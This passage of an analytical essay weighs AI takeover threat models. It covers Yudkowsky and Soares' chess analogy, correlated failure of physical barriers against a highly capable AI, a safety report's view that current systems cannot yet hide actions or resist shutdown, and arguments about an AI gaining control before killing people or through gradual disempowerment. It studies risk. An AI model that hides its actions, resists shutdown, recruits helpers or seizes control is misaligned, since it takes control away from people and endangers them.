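Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect such barriers to fail. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people would lose to a superintelligent AI even though nobody can say how, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess program without predicting its moves. They also expect it to find people willing to act for it. Listing known barriers doesn't answer this argument, because a much more intelligent opponent might find a route that none of them blocks. But the chess comparison is weakened by the fact that both players start with the same pieces,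 while an AI with no hands, transmitters or explosives starts at a disadvantage. A chess program can still lose to a grandmaster if it starts without its queen.

Part of this disagreement is about whether the barriers are independent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI is so capable that it passes each of the three barriers with a probability of 0.9. Otherwise it passes each with a probability of only about 0.011. Averaged over both cases, each barrier still fails one time in ten. But the chance that all three fail is

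0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.011³ ≈ 0.073

which is more than seventy times the 0.001 for independent barriers. Separate keys and separate networks don't remove this kind of dependence, because it comes from the attacker's ability. Someone who takes the possibility of such an AI seriously will therefore find a row of good barriers much less comforting than someone who imagines a skilled human hacker.

Current systems don't seem that capable. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown, among other things. That judgement predates the Zero Energy results, which show progress in planning a long attack but not in hiding or resisting shutdown.

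Others think an AI would have little reason to seize weapons. In a reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI would gain control before killing people. Whoever controls a population can kill it with simple technology, as past genocides show, and an AI with lasting control would be in no hurry. This is a good objection to studies that look only for a destructive enough weapon. But those genocides required large numbers of armed helpers, and an AI would need people or machines to do the same work. It would therefore still face the physical obstacle, but earlier, while it was gaining control.

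An AI might get past that stage if people handed over control themselves. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments have had to take account of their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need weakens as machines replace people. For example, an army that lets software choose targets, launch drones and approve attacks will have fewer people who can refuse an order, even if no hostile AI ever breaks into its network.
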